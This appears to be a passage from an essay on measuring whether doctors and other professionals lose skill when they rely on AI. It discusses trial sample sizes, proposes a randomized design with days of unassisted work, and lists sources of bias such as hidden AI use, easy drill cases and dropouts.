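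Individual results are easy to overinterpret. In the Norwegian trial, Pedersen and colleagues describe individual doctors as having lost or gained skill. Among the experienced doctors, one's rate fell from 36% to 28% and another's rose from 14% to 28%. Neither change is large enough to rule out chance, and the second doctor did only 47 examinations in the last phase.

The trial's planned sample was also too small. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 examinations per phase in each experience group to detect a change from 30% to 35%. The formula above gives twice that number. With 688, they would detect such a change in one group only about half the time. They later enlarged the trial, but "no significant change" in either group is still weak evidence that nothing changed.

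At the Polish doctors' pace, pooling the results of all 19 would give the hospital 820 unassisted examinations in about four months. The hospital could then tell whether the group's skill had declined, but not which doctors had become less skilled.

However, pooled cases aren't fully independent, because results from the same doctor tend to be similar. A common correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per doctor and ρ measures that similarity. If 20 doctors each contribute 41 cases and ρ is assumed to be 0.02, the required sample rises from 820 cases to about 1,480. Comparing the same doctors before and after removes the stable differences between them, but not differences in how much each one changes. If some doctors lose a lot of skill and others lose none, the study needs more doctors as well as more cases.

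Test sets are more practical for assessing individuals because they contain many abnormal cases. The English eye programme calculated that 191 images a year, 40% of them abnormal, would be enough to reliably distinguish graders with a sensitivity of 80% from good graders, who reach 95%. With 30% abnormal, it would need 254 images. Raising the cut-off from 80% to 85% would increase that to 479. Adding more abnormal images would shorten the test, but graders would come to expect disease in every image.

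### A trial of unassisted work

The trial design below would suit experienced people who read medical images, and other employers could adapt it.

1. Everyone takes a 200-case test without AI, on supervised computers, before the trial begins.
2. Within each workplace, a computer randomly assigns people to no unassisted work, one day a month or one day a week. They use AI the rest of the time. The organizers choose the cases for unassisted days at random.
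3. The group with no unassisted work is the control group. If some workplaces haven't yet introduced AI, their staff take the same tests, to show how much scores change for other reasons.
4. People submit sealed answers, which they can't change later, and the scorers don't know who belongs to which group.
5. After a year, everyone stops using AI for a two-week washout period. They take a second test on the first day and a third on the last, with new cases of similar difficulty.
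6. The organizers also record speed, reactions to planted errors, performance on whole cases and the output lost to unassisted work.

Organizers need to test people at both the start and end of the washout, because two weeks of practice without AI might restore some of the skill they want to measure. The first test shows how people would cope if the AI failed today, and the second shows how much they recover.

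The trial would need about 30 people in each group to detect a five-point difference in test scores between two groups, and about 84 in each to detect a three-point difference. These figures assume that scores have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, which is close to the spread in Scotland, and that baseline and final scores have a correlation of 0.5. With three groups and some people leaving, a trial able to detect the three-point difference would need around 300 people, so several hospitals would have to take part.

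The organizers should decide in advance which results would count against the practice. If people who did no unassisted work scored as well after a year as those who did a day of it each week, the practice would have been unnecessary, at least for that job and that length of time. A small trial's estimate would be too uncertain to establish this. With 84 people per group, a measured difference of zero would have a margin of error of about two points, which would rule out a three-point benefit.

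If instead all three groups declined equally while staff at workplaces without AI did not, that would suggest that AI had harmed the groups' skills and that unassisted days had failed to protect them. Or the weekly group might do better on the first day of the washout but no better on the last. Two weeks of preparation would then do as much good as a year of practice, and weekly sessions would be worthwhile only where people might have to take over suddenly.

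Researchers in Britain could run a cheaper study using tests that already exist. Because PERFORMS is compulsory, readers in the EDITH screening trial should have scores from before they started using AI. Researchers could compare changes in these readers' scores with changes in the scores of readers at hospitals that hadn't yet adopted AI, provided everyone took the test unaided. This couldn't replace random assignment, because hospitals that adopt AI early may differ from the rest. It would also test the effect of AI rather than the effect of unassisted practice.

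### What can distort the results

People try harder when they know someone is scoring them, so a score that falls despite this effort is fairly strong evidence of lost skill. A steady score is weaker evidence that skill is preserved, since it may show only that people can still do the work when they concentrate. Slipping test cases into ordinary work, as the Houston crime laboratory does, gives a better idea of their usual performance.

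Hidden AI use is more damaging, because it raises the scores of the people who depend on AI most. Codeforces banned AI from its rated contests in September 2024 but can't check whether competitors comply. The ICPC and IOI rules don't mention AI by name, but keep it out by banning personal devices and outside communication. An employer would do better to copy these bans than to ask staff to sign a promise not to use AI.

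Managers may also choose easy cases for AI-off drills, often for the good reason that these are safer, but this can hide a loss of skill. Suppose an analyst gets 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones right. On a first test with equal numbers of each, the analyst scores 82.5%. A year later, the analyst gets only 60% of hard cases right, but four-fifths of the drill cases are easy, so the score rises to 88%. Choosing cases at random, or reporting scores for easy and hard cases separately, would prevent this.

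Reusing the same cases can have a similar effect if people remember the answers. A few repeated cases are useful for checking that two tests are equally hard, but the rest should be new.

Some measures are only proxies for skill. The Norwegian trial counted only polyps of at least five millimetres, and Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that less experienced doctors may overestimate polyp size. A doctor who records a four-millimetre polyp as five can raise the detection rate without finding any more polyps. In software, the number of code changes has the same weakness. A better test would be whether a programmer can fix a bug without creating another.

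Agreement with the AI is an especially poor measure of competence, because people can agree by copying its answers. Ong and colleagues suggest monitoring agreement as a possible sign of over-reliance.

Dropouts can also make a programme look successful. If people who struggle without AI leave the trial or skip the tests, the average score will rise. The English eye programme gives an amber flag to graders who complete fewer than ten sets in a year, so they can't avoid attention by missing tests. A trial should follow up everyone it assigned, including people who gave up their unassisted days, and count them in their original group.
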